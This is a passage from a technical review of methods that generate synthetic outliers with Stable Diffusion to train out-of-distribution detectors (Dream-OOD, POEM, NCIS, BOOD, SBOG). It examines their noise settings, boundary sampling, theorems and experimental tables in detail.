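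$$\lVert v \rVert \approx \sqrt{1 + 768\sigma^2}, \qquad \cos(v, z_i) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 768\sigma^2}}.$$

The cosine is the more important of the two, because step 3 rescales $v$ and only its direction survives.

Du and colleagues got their best results with a setting of 0.03, which they call a variance. If it is a variance, the noise has a length of about 4.8, compared with 1 for the embedding, and the cosine is about 0.20, so the sample points 78° away from its anchor. But variances and standard deviations are easily confused in papers and code. If 0.03 is the standard deviation, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.0009, the noise has a length of 0.83, and the cosine is about 0.77, an angle of 40°. The table gives both readings for several settings, including 0.01, which Du and colleagues chose for Dream-ID, their method for generating extra pictures of the known classes.

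| Setting | Noise length if variance | Cosine | Noise length if standard deviation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.03 | 4.8 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.06 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 1.66 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 0.08 | 5.5 | 0.18 |

For comparison, two unrelated random directions in this space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

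The Dream-ID results make the second reading, that 0.01 is a standard deviation, more plausible. If 0.01 were the variance, Dream-ID's samples would point 70° away from the pictures they came from, and almost all of each vector would be random. Yet the generated pictures resembled the training data and improved the classifier when they carried the anchor's label. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives an angle of about 15°, which fits that result much better. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows in advance how far a vector can turn before Stable Diffusion stops producing pictures of a hen. Anyone who reuses the value should check how the released code applies it.

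The reading also affects how much the choice of anchors can matter. Suppose the $k$-th neighbour is at a distance of 0.6 from an edge anchor and 0.3 from a central one. Adding noise of length 4.8 increases these distances to about 4.84 and 4.81. Samples around any training image would then be about equally far from the data, so the sampler would hardly have needed to look for edge anchors. With noise of length 0.83, the distances are 1.02 and 0.88, so an edge anchor still gives a sample noticeably farther from the data.

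The final filter has less effect than a two-dimensional drawing would suggest, because noise vectors in 768 dimensions vary in length by only about 2.5% around the average. Choosing the most remote of many candidates therefore increases the distance from the data only slightly, and $\sigma$ largely determines how far away the outliers lie.

Du and colleagues tested six noise levels from 0.02 to 0.2. The best AUROC came at 0.03, and the pictures for classes such as *jellyfish* and *ladybug* looked steadily less like the class as the noise increased. At 0.2 the outliers were so far from the ID data that they no longer helped the classifier learn a tight boundary. Tao and colleagues also saw worse results with very large noise, but suggested that the outliers then overlap severely with the ID data. Du and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, at least for Dream-OOD, because a random step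 in hundreds of dimensions has almost no chance of hitting another cluster. Overlap can happen in two dimensions, where a big step from one cluster may land in another.

Overlap is a more realistic danger when the noise is small. *OVOR* (2024), which adapts NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes over time, points out that the sampler can return outliers that lie among the training samples. None of the four steps prevents this. The filter keeps the most remote candidate around each anchor, even if every candidate is well inside the class.

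### Why outliers near the data should help

The usual argument for near outliers begins with the loss. Suppose the detector gives each picture a score $s$, positive if the picture looks ID and negative if it looks OOD, and training uses a logistic loss. The loss on an outlier and its slope are

$$\ell(s) = \log(1 + e^{s}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{ds} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The slope is the weight an outlier has in training the network. An outlier that scores −6 has a weight of about 0.0025, while one that scores −0.5 has a weight of about 0.38, so it takes roughly 150 outliers of the first kind to have as much effect as one of the second. Once the network confidently rejects an outlier, further training on it changes the network very little.

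It is less certain than the arithmetic above that outliers close to the ID data are the ones with scores near zero. An ordinary classifier can be confident about pictures that have nothing to do with its classes, such as the house number shown to a CIFAR-10 network. If the detector gives such a picture a score of 3, the picture gets a weight of 0.95, more than an outlier near the boundary. Remote outliers are therefore useful until the detector learns to reject them, after which near outliers provide most of the training signal.

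The argument also assumes that a network which rejects near outliers will reject remote ones too. That held in the toy experiment of Lee and colleagues, where a hundred points were enough to surround the data in a plane. In 768 dimensions, it would take more than $10^{40}$ outliers to have one within 60° of every direction on the sphere, and Dream-OOD generates $10^5$. The real data may vary in far fewer than 768 directions, but any protection against remote outliers still has to come from how the network generalises. Experiments are needed to test whether it generalises in this way.

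Finally, the generated outliers must actually be out of distribution. A generated picture of an ordinary hen might score 5, because the detector correctly classifies it as ID. If training treats it as an outlier, the slope formula gives it a weight of 0.99, so it affects the detector more than any correctly labelled near outlier does. *OVOR* describes the same problem with an energy-based loss, where outliers that lie among the training samples get energy scores very far from the target for outliers. Generating outliers closer to the ID data therefore makes the correct ones more informative but also produces more mistakes, which get the largest weights.

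### What POEM adds

Du and colleagues cite *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) for the claim that boundary outliers are the most effective. POEM selects outliers from a large collection of real pictures instead of generating them. It chooses them by estimating how close each picture is to the detector's decision boundary.

POEM estimates the log-odds that a picture is an outlier with a linear function of the network's features, $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, so the boundary is where $f(x) = 0$. Because the weights $w$ are uncertain, each round of training draws them at random from a distribution over plausible values instead of using a single best estimate. This technique, called Thompson sampling, varies the estimated boundary between rounds. POEM then computes a boundary score, $-|f(x)|$, which is highest near the boundary, for 400,000 candidate pictures. It trains the classifier for one epoch on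 the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures together with the ID data.

Ming and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simple model. The ID features follow a round Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions, and the outliers follow a Gaussian of the same size on the opposite side, $\mathcal{N}(-\mu, \sigma^2 I)$. The classifier accepts $x$ as ID if $\hat\theta^\top x$ is positive, where $\hat\theta$ is the sum of the ID examples minus the sum of the $n$ outliers, divided by the total number of examples. The theorem assumes that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is much larger than $\sigma$ and that the outliers have an average $|f(x)|$ of at most $\epsilon$. Then, with high probability,

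$$\frac{\mu^\top \hat\theta}{\sigma \lVert\hat\theta\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \sigma^2\epsilon/2}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}}.$$

A larger value on the left means fewer errors. Outliers nearer the boundary have a smaller $\epsilon$, which raises the right-hand side and so gives a better guarantee for the same number of outliers.

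In this model, the better guarantee comes with a worse classifier. Take $\sigma = 1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$, a thousand dimensions, and a hundred examples on each side. The error rate, calculated directly, is about 0.8% with randomly drawn outliers and about 4.7% with outliers exactly on the boundary. This classifier averages its examples. A typical outlier lies near $-\mu$, so subtracting it turns $\hat\theta$ in the right direction, whereas an outlier on the boundary has no component along $\mu$ and adds only noise. (With a larger $\lVert\mu\rVert$, as the theorem assumes, both error rates are tiny, but the rate with boundary outliers is still higher.) A neural network trained with a logistic or energy loss does not average like this, so the calculation is no argument against boundary outliers in general. But the theorem gives them little support. It also assumes a single cluster of outliers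 on the far side, which is nothing like the surroundings of a hundred image classes.

The experiments are more informative. Ming and colleagues compared three ways of choosing outliers from the same collection, with the same network design:

| Choice of outliers | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6% | 19.3% |
| Greedy, using the current confidence estimate | 4.4% | 20.0% |
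| POEM | 2.5% | 15.1% |

Tripling the number of random outliers on CIFAR-100 lowered FPR95 by less than 0.1 points, so POEM's improvement does not come from using more outliers. But the greedy method is also designed to select difficult outliers, and it did no better than random selection there. Choosing outliers close to an estimated boundary seems to help only if the selection also allows for errors in that estimate.

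Dream-OOD resembles the greedy method in that it computes the k-NN distances once, from a finished encoder, and never revises the anchors as the final classifier learns. The Gaussian noise adds variety around each anchor but does not account for uncertainty about which training images lie at the edge. POEM measures closeness with the features of the network being trained, whereas Dream-OOD uses the space of a separate encoder. An embedding at the edge of that space may decode into an image that the classifier already rejects easily.

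### Four alternatives to edge sampling

Du and colleagues tested Dream-OOD against four simpler ways of producing outliers with Stable Diffusion, generating the same number of pictures each time:

- **Gaussian noise** added to the class names' token embeddings. A sweep from 0.01 to 0.10 gave 0.03 as the best setting here too.
- **Learnable noise**, which training pushes away from the ID features.
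- **Interpolation**, which takes the point halfway between two class names. Du and colleagues chose the halfway point after trying nine mixing weights.
- **Names of other classes**, the workaround described earlier.

The first row of the table is the maximum softmax score on a classifier trained without outliers.

| Outliers | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
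| None | 90.0% | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.9% | 88.8% | 45.3% |
| Learnable noise | 91.5% | 87.7% | 48.1% |
| Interpolation | 90.8% | 87.1% | 43.4% |
| Other class names | 87.8% | 85.9% | 49.9% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 90.2% | 40.3% |

Dream-OOD came first on all three measures. The most relevant comparison for the sampler is the Gaussian-noise method, which adds similar noise but starts from one vector per class and ignores where the training pictures lie. Du and colleagues observed that its pictures tend to be either ordinary members of the class or far removed from it. Replacing it with Dream-OOD raised AUROC by 2.1 points on ImageNet-100 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. These gains include the effects of the encoder and the filter as well as the edge anchors. Adding the same noise to randomly chosen training embeddings would isolate the anchors' effect.

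The other rows fit the argument for near outliers less well. Learnable noise produced pictures unrelated to the ID classes, yet on ImageNet-100 its AUROC was within about half a point of Dream-OOD's, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. If closeness to the ID data were essential, these pictures should have done much worse. On CIFAR-100, however, the detector trained on them was about 2.4 points behind in AUROC and accepted noticeably more outliers.

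Training on interpolated outliers gave slightly better detection than the baseline on ImageNet-100 and far better detection on CIFAR-100, even though most of the pictures still belonged to one of the ID classes. Du and colleagues blame this overlap for making interpolation ineffective, but training a network to reject pictures of its own classes should make detection worse. On CIFAR-100, even the worst of the alternatives raised AUROC by more than nine points. So on small images, almost any generated pictures provide a large part of the improvement, and the edge sampler adds the last few points.

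### Sparse embeddings and rare members of a class

How rare an image is depends on the space in which density is measured. If a quantity $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, no value is rarer than any other. But its square, $u = x^2$, has density $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, which is high near 0 and lowest at 1. Examples near 1 now look sparse, although only the scale has changed. An encoder similarly changes the scale in hundreds of dimensions, stretching the differences that help to separate the classes in its training set and compressing the others. A hen photographed against snow might lie at the edge of the hen cluster in one encoder's space and in the middle of it in another's.

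Some encoders are evidently better than others for finding outliers, as the effect of the compact-cluster loss on NPOS showed. But training imposes the compact clusters on the pictures, and the points at a cluster's edge are the pictures that were hardest for the encoder to place. A picture of a hen may be hard to place because its label is wrong, because the hen is small or half hidden, or because the collection has few photographs of its breed.

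In all but the first case, the anchor is a genuine member of its class, so a low density doesn't imply that a picture has left the class. Du and colleagues mention earlier work by Sehwag and others, who steered a diffusion model towards low-density regions while keeping its pictures inside the ID classes, to generate rare but valid examples. Dream-OOD searches similar regions for pictures to reject, and only the step away from the anchor separates the two aims.

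A second result from Dream-ID suggests that this step does not always leave the class. When Du and colleagues ran Dream-ID with the noise setting used for the outliers, 0.03, the classifier's accuracy was 87.3%, the same as without any extra pictures. If the noise had moved many pictures out of their class, their labels would have been wrong and accuracy should have fallen. Noise of this size therefore probably keeps most pictures in their class. Dream-ID's anchors came from the dense middle of each cluster, and a sample from the edge is more likely to fall outside the class. Even so, some of Dream-OOD's outliers are probably unusual members of the known classes, and later methods add a separate check that a sample has left its class.

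The standard metrics don't reveal the resulting errors well. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID pictures, so it doesn't penalize rejecting the other 5%, which need not be a random sample. They could all be white hens, or pedestrians in wheelchairs in a system for road scenes. Classification accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because a network can classify a rare picture correctly even when its OOD score causes the system to discard the answer. Finding these errors would require measuring rejection rates separately for common and rare ID pictures, for example by grouping the test set by k-NN distance in an encoder that wasn't used to make the outliers.

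## Other ways to find the edge of the training distribution

The k-NN distance can be the same for an unusual hen, a mislabelled picture and a vector that Stable Diffusion would turn into a shapeless blur. Three later methods replace it with more specific criteria. NCIS finds quantities that stay almost constant within a class and generates vectors for which those quantities take different values. BOOD moves an embedding until the encoder assigns it to a different class. SBOG (Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation) uses a smoothed version of the k-NN distance and also requires each sample to stay similar to its class name.

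### NCIS: quantities that stay constant within a class

The NCIS sampler starts from the diffusion model's embedding of each training image, along with the class labels. Its main idea comes from detectors that work without labels. In *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) describe training data by its invariants, which are functions that are close to zero on all the training data but can take other values elsewhere.

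The simplest invariants are the linear ones described earlier, which principal component analysis (PCA) can find. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses them to generate outliers from a classifier's features. Linear invariants miss curved relationships. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates $(a, b)$ and every hen lies on the curve $a = b^2$, with $b$ between −2 and 2. Both coordinates vary, and so does every weighted sum of them, so PCA finds nothing constant. But $a - b^2$ is zero for every hen.

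NCIS learns such quantities with a network made of two kinds of layer. A rotation layer turns the whole space and shifts it by a constant. A coupling layer splits the vector into halves and uses one half, together with the class $y$, to shift the other:

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (a + t(b, y),\; b)$$

Here $t$ is a small neural network. In the example, it only needs to learn $t(b, \text{hen}) = -b^2$. Anyone who knows $b$ and $y$ can undo the shift by subtracting it, so the whole network can run backwards. The sampler then has four steps:

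1. Train the network so that the first $K$ output coordinates are close to zero for every training embedding.
2. For each class, fit a Gaussian to the outputs, with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y + \lambda I$.
3. Draw vectors from this Gaussian and keep those in its low-likelihood regions.
4. Run the network backwards to turn each vector into an embedding, which replaces the class name in the prompt.

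For example, a hen at $(4, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$ in the new coordinates. Changing the first coordinate to 0.3 and running the network backwards gives $(4.3, 2)$, just off the curve. A Gaussian fitted to the original coordinates would model this class badly, because its centre would lie inside the bend, where there are no hens.

The network must preserve volume because otherwise training could satisfy the first step trivially by multiplying a coordinate by 0.001. The coordinate would then be close to zero for every input, including outliers, and would carry no information about the class. Rotations and shifts cannot do this because they leave all volumes unchanged (the determinant of the Jacobian is 1), whereas shrinking one coordinate also shrinks the volume. Preserving volume also means that a vector has the same probability density in both coordinate systems, so a sample that is unlikely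 under the Gaussian is just as unlikely under the curved distribution of embeddings.

Volume preservation still allows some shortcuts. A network can multiply one coordinate by 0.001 and another by 1,000 without changing the volume, and it needs only one coupling layer between two rotations to do this. The earlier paper includes a second loss that would penalise this shortcut. The loss sets the invariant coordinates to zero, maps the result back, and measures its distance from the original embedding. If a coordinate is near zero only because the network shrank it, setting it to zero erases real variation and the distance is large. Doorenbos and colleagues found that this loss made training more stable and improved detection, but they describe only the first loss for NCIS.

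The regulariser $\lambda$ controls how far the outliers are from the data. Suppose the variance across the training pictures of hens is 0.01 for an ordinary coordinate and $10^{-8}$ for an invariant one. With the default $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the ordinary variance grows by only 0.1%, while the standard deviation of the invariant coordinate grows about 32-fold. Even a typical draw clearly breaks the invariant but otherwise varies like a real hen. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the invariant coordinate's standard deviation grows only about 10-fold, so the outliers are harder to distinguish from the class. When Doorenbos and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-100, detection was best at about $10^{-6}$.

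They choose $K$ so that the invariant coordinates account for less than 2% of a class's variance, though the exact percentage makes little difference up to about 10%. The network trains in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. Most of the computing time goes to the embeddings, which took about 13 hours on eight data-centre cards for CIFAR-100. Using only some of the training pictures reduced performance very little. The curved map itself improved FPR95 by only 1.6 points in the component test described earlier.

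A weakness of this approach is that a quantity can be constant for reasons unrelated to the class. If every training photograph of a tractor was taken in daylight, brightness is nearly invariant, and changing it may produce an image of an ordinary tractor at dusk. NCIS has no separate check for this. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* also warns that synthetic outliers may overlap with normal data if the latent space does not separate normal from abnormal regions well.

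### BOOD: crossing a decision boundary

BOOD, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, starts from the same kind of encoder as Dream-OOD. This encoder also works as a classifier, which predicts the class whose token embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding $z$. BOOD perturbs $z$ in the direction that makes the correct class $y$ less likely:

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z^{(k)}), y)\big)$$

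The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the classifier $f$ predicts $y$. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each coordinate, so every coordinate moves by the same amount, $\alpha = 0.015$. This is a standard way to construct adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, although here it acts on an embedding rather than on pixels. The procedure is as follows:

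1. For each training embedding, repeat the update until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100 steps. The number of steps serves as the distance to the decision boundary.
2. Keep the $r$% of embeddings with the fewest steps, where $r = 5$.
3. Move each of these across the boundary and continue for $c$ more steps.
4. Decode the resulting vectors with Stable Diffusion.

For example, suppose that an embedding has two coordinates, its scores for *hen* and *jellyfish*, and that each step subtracts 0.015 from the first and adds 0.015 to the second. A hen picture at $(0.60, 0.50)$ reaches $(0.54, 0.56)$ after four steps and the prediction flips, so its distance is 4. A more typical hen at $(0.80, 0.30)$ needs 17 steps, so BOOD would choose the first picture. With $c = 2$, the first picture's embedding moves two more steps, to $(0.51, 0.59)$.

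The step count is only a rough measure of the shortest distance. A step that changes all 768 coordinates by 0.015 has a length of about 0.42, which is large relative to an embedding of length 1. If the embeddings had that length, nearly all of them would cross the boundary within a few steps, and many would have the same step count. But *BOOD* reports that most embeddings cross only when the maximum number of steps is fairly large, so the vectors it perturbs are probably longer than 1. Interpreting $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing the scale of the encoder's output.

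Some independent evidence supports looking near decision boundaries. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) found that ID features tended to be farther from these boundaries than OOD features in two CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier. But an outlier that a classifier labels with great confidence can still lie far from any boundary.

### Does crossing a boundary leave the training distribution?

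*BOOD*'s algorithm guarantees only that an outlier's predicted class has changed, not that the outlier lies just outside the boundary of the training data, as the paper's lay summary says. Hens and jellyfish are both ID classes, so an outlier that crosses the boundary from hens to jellyfish may still be in-distribution. In the example above, a real jellyfish picture could easily lie at $(0.50, 0.60)$, close to where the "outlier" ended up. If Stable Diffusion then draws a jellyfish, the detector learns to reject one of its own ID classes.

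*BOOD* partly concedes this. It tested values of $c$ from 0 to 5 and got the best results with 2. Larger values gradually turned the pictures into members of other classes or moved them outside the distribution. The paper also lists as a limitation that the classifier can be wrong about unfamiliar vectors, so its prediction may flip in the wrong place.

An experiment on CIFAR-100 shows how harmful ID pictures can be as outliers:

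| Starting embeddings | Moved across the boundary | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 5% | No | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Random | Yes | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| Closest 5% | Yes | 10.7% | 97.4% |

The first row decodes real training embeddings without changing them, so most of the pictures should belong to the known classes. The detector trained on them has an AUROC of 7.8%, which means that it usually ranks OOD pictures as more in-distribution than ID ones. If BOOD's vectors had mostly decoded into ordinary jellyfish, the detector in the last row would probably have failed in a similar way. The objection therefore probably applies to only some of the samples. The evidence isn't conclusive, because interpolated class names also produced mostly ID pictures and still improved detection on CIFAR-100. Asking people to label BOOD's pictures would be a more direct test.

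The sign function may explain why the vectors don't just become members of the next class. The gradient is a combination of the token embeddings, but taking the sign of each coordinate changes its direction. If the gradient's coordinates follow a bell curve, each step moves the vector about three quarters as far sideways as it does along the gradient. Most of that sideways movement is in directions that the encoder's classifier ignores but Stable Diffusion may not. BOOD's samples would then differ from real jellyfish in ways that the encoder cannot detect, which would make them useful outliers partly by accident.

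This would also help explain the second row of the table. Embeddings chosen at random also end up just past a boundary, but they take more steps to get there and drift farther sideways. Their much worse FPR95 suggests that an outlier needs to stay close to a real picture as well as be near the boundary.

*BOOD* also tested replacing the directed steps with Gaussian noise, which gave an FPR95 of 19.0%, and moving embeddings away from the centre of their class, which gave 40.5%. Directed steps worked better than both, but random noise achieved most of the benefit.

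The remaining settings involve trade-offs. A smaller $\alpha$ distinguishes more finely between embeddings at similar distances and follows the gradient more accurately. *BOOD* tested keeping 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the embeddings. A moderate share worked best, since a small one limits variety and a large one includes pictures far from any boundary. Variety is limited even at 5%. The paper reports that the outlier vectors for CIFAR-100 take up 7.32 MB, which is the size of 2,500 vectors with 768 four-byte coordinates, or 5% of the 50,000 training pictures. BOOD generates 100,000 pictures, so each vector must supply about 40, which differ only in the diffusion model's starting noise.

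Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how to add the check that BOOD lacks, although their method works with feature vectors instead of pictures. They start halfway between two neighbouring classes and move in the direction that increases the average k-NN distance to both. They point out that this distance ignores how likely a point is to be ID, so a vector moving away from both hens and jellyfish can end up among the ladybugs. They therefore estimate the ID density at each new point and reject the point if its density is much higher than at the start.

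### SBOG: a smoothed distance to the training data

*Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) argues that low density alone is not enough to identify a useful outlier. A vector in a sparse region may be near an informative class boundary, but it may also have drifted towards another class or to a place from which the generator cannot produce a meaningful picture. SBOG therefore combines a measure of sparseness with a semantic condition.

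The measure, which they call the Sinkhorn outlier energy, is

$$E(z) = -\varepsilon \log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{d(z, z_i)}{\varepsilon}\right)\right],$$

where $d(z, z_i)$ is the cost of moving from training embedding $z_i$ to $z$, and $\varepsilon$ controls the smoothing. (This energy is unrelated to the energy score of a classifier, despite the similar formula.) Suppose there are three training embeddings with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.0001, their mean is 0.168, and the energy is about 0.18. This is much closer to the smallest cost than to the average of 0.4. Reducing the largest cost from 0.9 to 0.5 would change the energy by only about 0.001. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks the energy approaches the smallest cost, and as it grows the energy approaches the average.

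The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Sinkhorn's version adds a penalty that makes the solution smoother. Sun and Liu prove that the energy is the solution of a small problem of this type:

$$E(z) = \min_{w}\left\{\sum_i w_i\, d(z, z_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i w_i \log(n w_i)\right\}$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and give the share that each training embedding contributes. The first term favours nearby embeddings, and the second penalises relying on only a few. In the example, the best weights are about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002. The first term is then 0.127 and the second is 0.051, which again add up to 0.18.

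When the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and all training embeddings have equal weight, the energy is $-\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of the density given by kernel density estimation (KDE), plus a constant. KDE is a standard technique that places a small Gaussian bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. The energy therefore ranks points in the same order as KDE, from densest to sparsest.

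Sun and Liu present this as a special case, but it seems to cover their own experiments. They normalise the embeddings to length 1 and use a cosine cost. For such vectors, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, and the factor of one half only changes the width of the bumps. Any advantage over KDE in these experiments must therefore come from the choice of width, from which training embeddings enter the sum, or from other parts of the procedure. On images, for example, SBOG computes the energy from only the 128 nearest neighbours of each anchor.

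### Thresholds and the similarity filter

SBOG uses the energy in a procedure that otherwise resembles Dream-OOD's sampler:

1. Compute the energy of every training embedding and take those with the highest energies as boundary anchors.
2. Add Gaussian noise to an anchor to get a set of candidates, 256 at a time on images.
3. Keep candidates whose energy is at least $\tau_E$ and whose cosine similarity to the anchor's class token is at least $\tau_{\text{sem}}$.
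4. Decode the remaining candidate with the highest energy.

The threshold $\tau_E$ is the 95th percentile of the energies of the class's training embeddings. This setting also worked best in experiments on detecting anomalies in time series of sensor readings. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.432 at the 95th percentile, compared with 0.387 at the 50th and 0.384 at the 99th.

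The similarity condition stops candidates from drifting to other classes. Sun and Liu tested it by comparing the top 250 candidates with and without the filter:

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-class purity | 0.381 | 0.824 |
| Similarity to own class token | 0.329 | 0.602 |
| Margin over the closest other class | −0.074 | 0.220 |

Purity is the share of candidates whose nearest training embedding belongs to the intended class. Without the filter, more than 60% of candidates were closest to a picture of another class, which is strong evidence that searching for sparse regions is not enough. The mismatches probably arose mainly because the encoder had already placed many of the anchor pictures near the wrong class. The noise is less likely to be the main cause, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 turns a vector by only about 18°.

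However, a generator of ordinary hens would also have high purity, so high purity does not show that the samples are good outliers. The energy threshold is supposed to exclude ordinary samples, but it is set so that one in twenty real training embeddings also passes. The step away from the anchor is also not much larger than the roughly 15° that Dream-ID probably used to stay within a class. The filter therefore reduces the risk, present in BOOD, that outliers belong to a neighbouring class, but increases the risk of labelling rare members of the original class as outliers.

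### What the component tests show

To test the choice of anchors, Sun and Liu replaced it with k-NN distances or with KDE and left the rest of the image pipeline unchanged:

| Anchors | Similarity to class token | Diversity | Feasible yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.490 | 0.635 | 0.277 |
| KDE | 0.464 | 0.626 | 0.272 |
| SBOG | 0.691 | 0.835 | 0.490 |

The yield is the share of candidates that pass the similarity condition, multiplied by the average energy of those that pass. This measure favours SBOG, which chooses its anchors for their high energy. The figures of 0.490 and 0.277 therefore don't show that SBOG produces 77% more usable outliers.

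The other two columns are hard to reconcile. Diversity is one minus the average cosine between pairs of candidates. If a large set of unit vectors has an average cosine of 0.691 with one fixed direction, the average cosine between pairs must be at least about $0.691^2 = 0.48$. Diversity within a class could then be at most about 0.52, well below the reported 0.835. Perhaps the two columns describe different sets of candidates.

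The time-series tests separate the effects of the components more clearly. With the full method, 99.9% of the generated vectors had a nearest neighbour of the same class as their anchor. That share fell to 32.9% without the selection of high-energy anchors, but stayed near 99% without the threshold, or when SBOG no longer picked the highest-energy candidate. The last two components mainly affected the distance from class boundaries. Removing either one reduced the average margin over the nearest other class from 0.082 to 0.034.

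The outliers were also useful for training. Sun and Liu took CARLA, an existing anomaly detector that trains on synthetic anomalies, and changed only how it generates them. The average F1 score over five datasets was 0.432 with SBOG, 0.393 with KDE and 0.390 with k-NN distances.

### The theorems and the robust encoder

Sun and Liu also prove that the energy threshold is stable when there is enough data. For a fixed pool $\mathcal{V}$ of candidates, the accept-or-reject decisions match those for the true distribution with probability $1 - \delta$, provided that the number of training embeddings $n$ is large enough. One of the two conditions is

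$$n \ge \frac{2}{\underline{K}^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{V}|}{\delta},$$

where $\underline{K}$ is the smallest value of the average inside the logarithm of the energy, over all candidates. The difficulty is that SBOG looks for candidates for which this value is tiny. The reported yield of 0.490 implies that the average energy was at least 0.490. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a candidate with that energy has an average of $e^{-9.8}$, or about 0.00006. For 256 candidates and 95% confidence, the theorem would then require about six billion embeddings, while SBOG stores 1,000 per class. The decisions may still be stable in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Sun and Liu acknowledge that the bound becomes loose in weakly supported regions, and their experiments show that moderate smoothing makes the decisions more stable than very small values of $\varepsilon$.

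A second theorem bounds how much the sampler's output differs from what it would be if the energies came from the true distribution. The difference depends on how many anchors would change and how often a candidate is close to the threshold or to a tie. It vanishes as the energy estimates improve, provided such candidates also become rare. But the same would be true of a sampler that consistently generated points in the wrong place. Sun and Liu say that the result does not concern agreement with an independently defined boundary.

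They also connect the energy to distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the data. The same average of exponentials appears there as a normalising term. The connection motivates the choice of energy, but SBOG does not solve a robust optimisation problem to select outliers.

The robust variant of SBOG applies this idea to the encoder. For each class, it uses the lowest expected similarity over the distributions allowed in a neighbourhood of slightly altered pictures, rather than scoring only the original picture. This should make the distances around each picture more reliable.

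However, the formula lowers the scores of the wrong classes as well as the right one. If small changes can reduce a hen picture's *hen* score from 9 to 8 and its *jellyfish* score from 7 to 6, the difference is still 2 and the loss is unchanged. A true worst case would pair the lowest *hen* score with the highest *jellyfish* score. The variant's results are correspondingly mixed, with average FPR95 falling by 0.6 points on ImageNet-100 but rising by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100, although Sun and Liu describe the improvement as consistent.

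### A test with a known boundary

Nobody knows where the boundary of a class lies for real images, so Sun and Liu also ran an experiment in which they could calculate it. They simulated three kinds of time series and altered each one's average level, noise or dynamics. A good sampler should place its outliers in a narrow band where a series is slightly more likely to come from the altered process than from the normal one, and Sun and Liu could define this band because they knew the exact probabilities.

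SBOG placed 62.9% of its samples in the band, compared with 30.5% for KDE, 29.8% for k-NN distances and 22.9% for random negatives. The two density-based methods were only slightly more precise than random sampling, and this is the most direct evidence that low density is a poor guide on its own. SBOG's samples also covered more of the band, averaging 0.236 against 0.091 for random negatives. But in the region it covered worst, SBOG's coverage was only 0.012, almost the same as the 0.011 for random negatives in theirs.

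## Turning embeddings into images, and steering the image generator directly

Whichever sampler chooses it, an outlier embedding is only a list of 768 numbers until Stable Diffusion turns it into a picture. Dream-OOD does this as follows:

1. Rescale the sampled vector $v$ to the length of the class's original token embedding.
2. Put it in the place of the class name in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a hen".
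3. Run Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this prompt, starting from random noise.

Du and colleagues describe the first step as multiplying $v$ by the length of the token embedding. The result has the embedding's length only if $v$ has length 1, but the Gaussian noise has already stretched $v$ to about 1.3 (or 4.9, if the noise setting of 0.03 is a variance). Dividing $v$ by its own length first corrects this.

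The second step has a more important ambiguity. The new vector could enter CLIP's text encoder in place of the looked-up embedding for "hen", as in textual inversion, or it could replace one of the encoder's output vectors. The Dream-OOD paper uses "token embedding" for the output of the text encoder, which doesn't settle the question. In CLIP's text encoder, each position takes in information from the words before it. The positions after "hen", including the padding at the end of the prompt, therefore also carry information about the word, and the denoiser uses all of them. If the new vector replaces only one output, the information about "hen" in later positions may pull the picture back towards the class. If it enters the encoder, the later positions reflect the new vector instead. A reimplementation would need to check the released code, because the same noise could have quite different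 effects in the two cases.

### Pictures that change too little or too much

The pictures of *beaver*, *apron* and *strawberry* also drift gradually as the noise grows, like those of *jellyfish* and *ladybug*. Du and colleagues consider the pictures at a noise setting of 0.03 visually meaningful. But a smooth progression in a few examples doesn't guarantee that one setting works for every sample.

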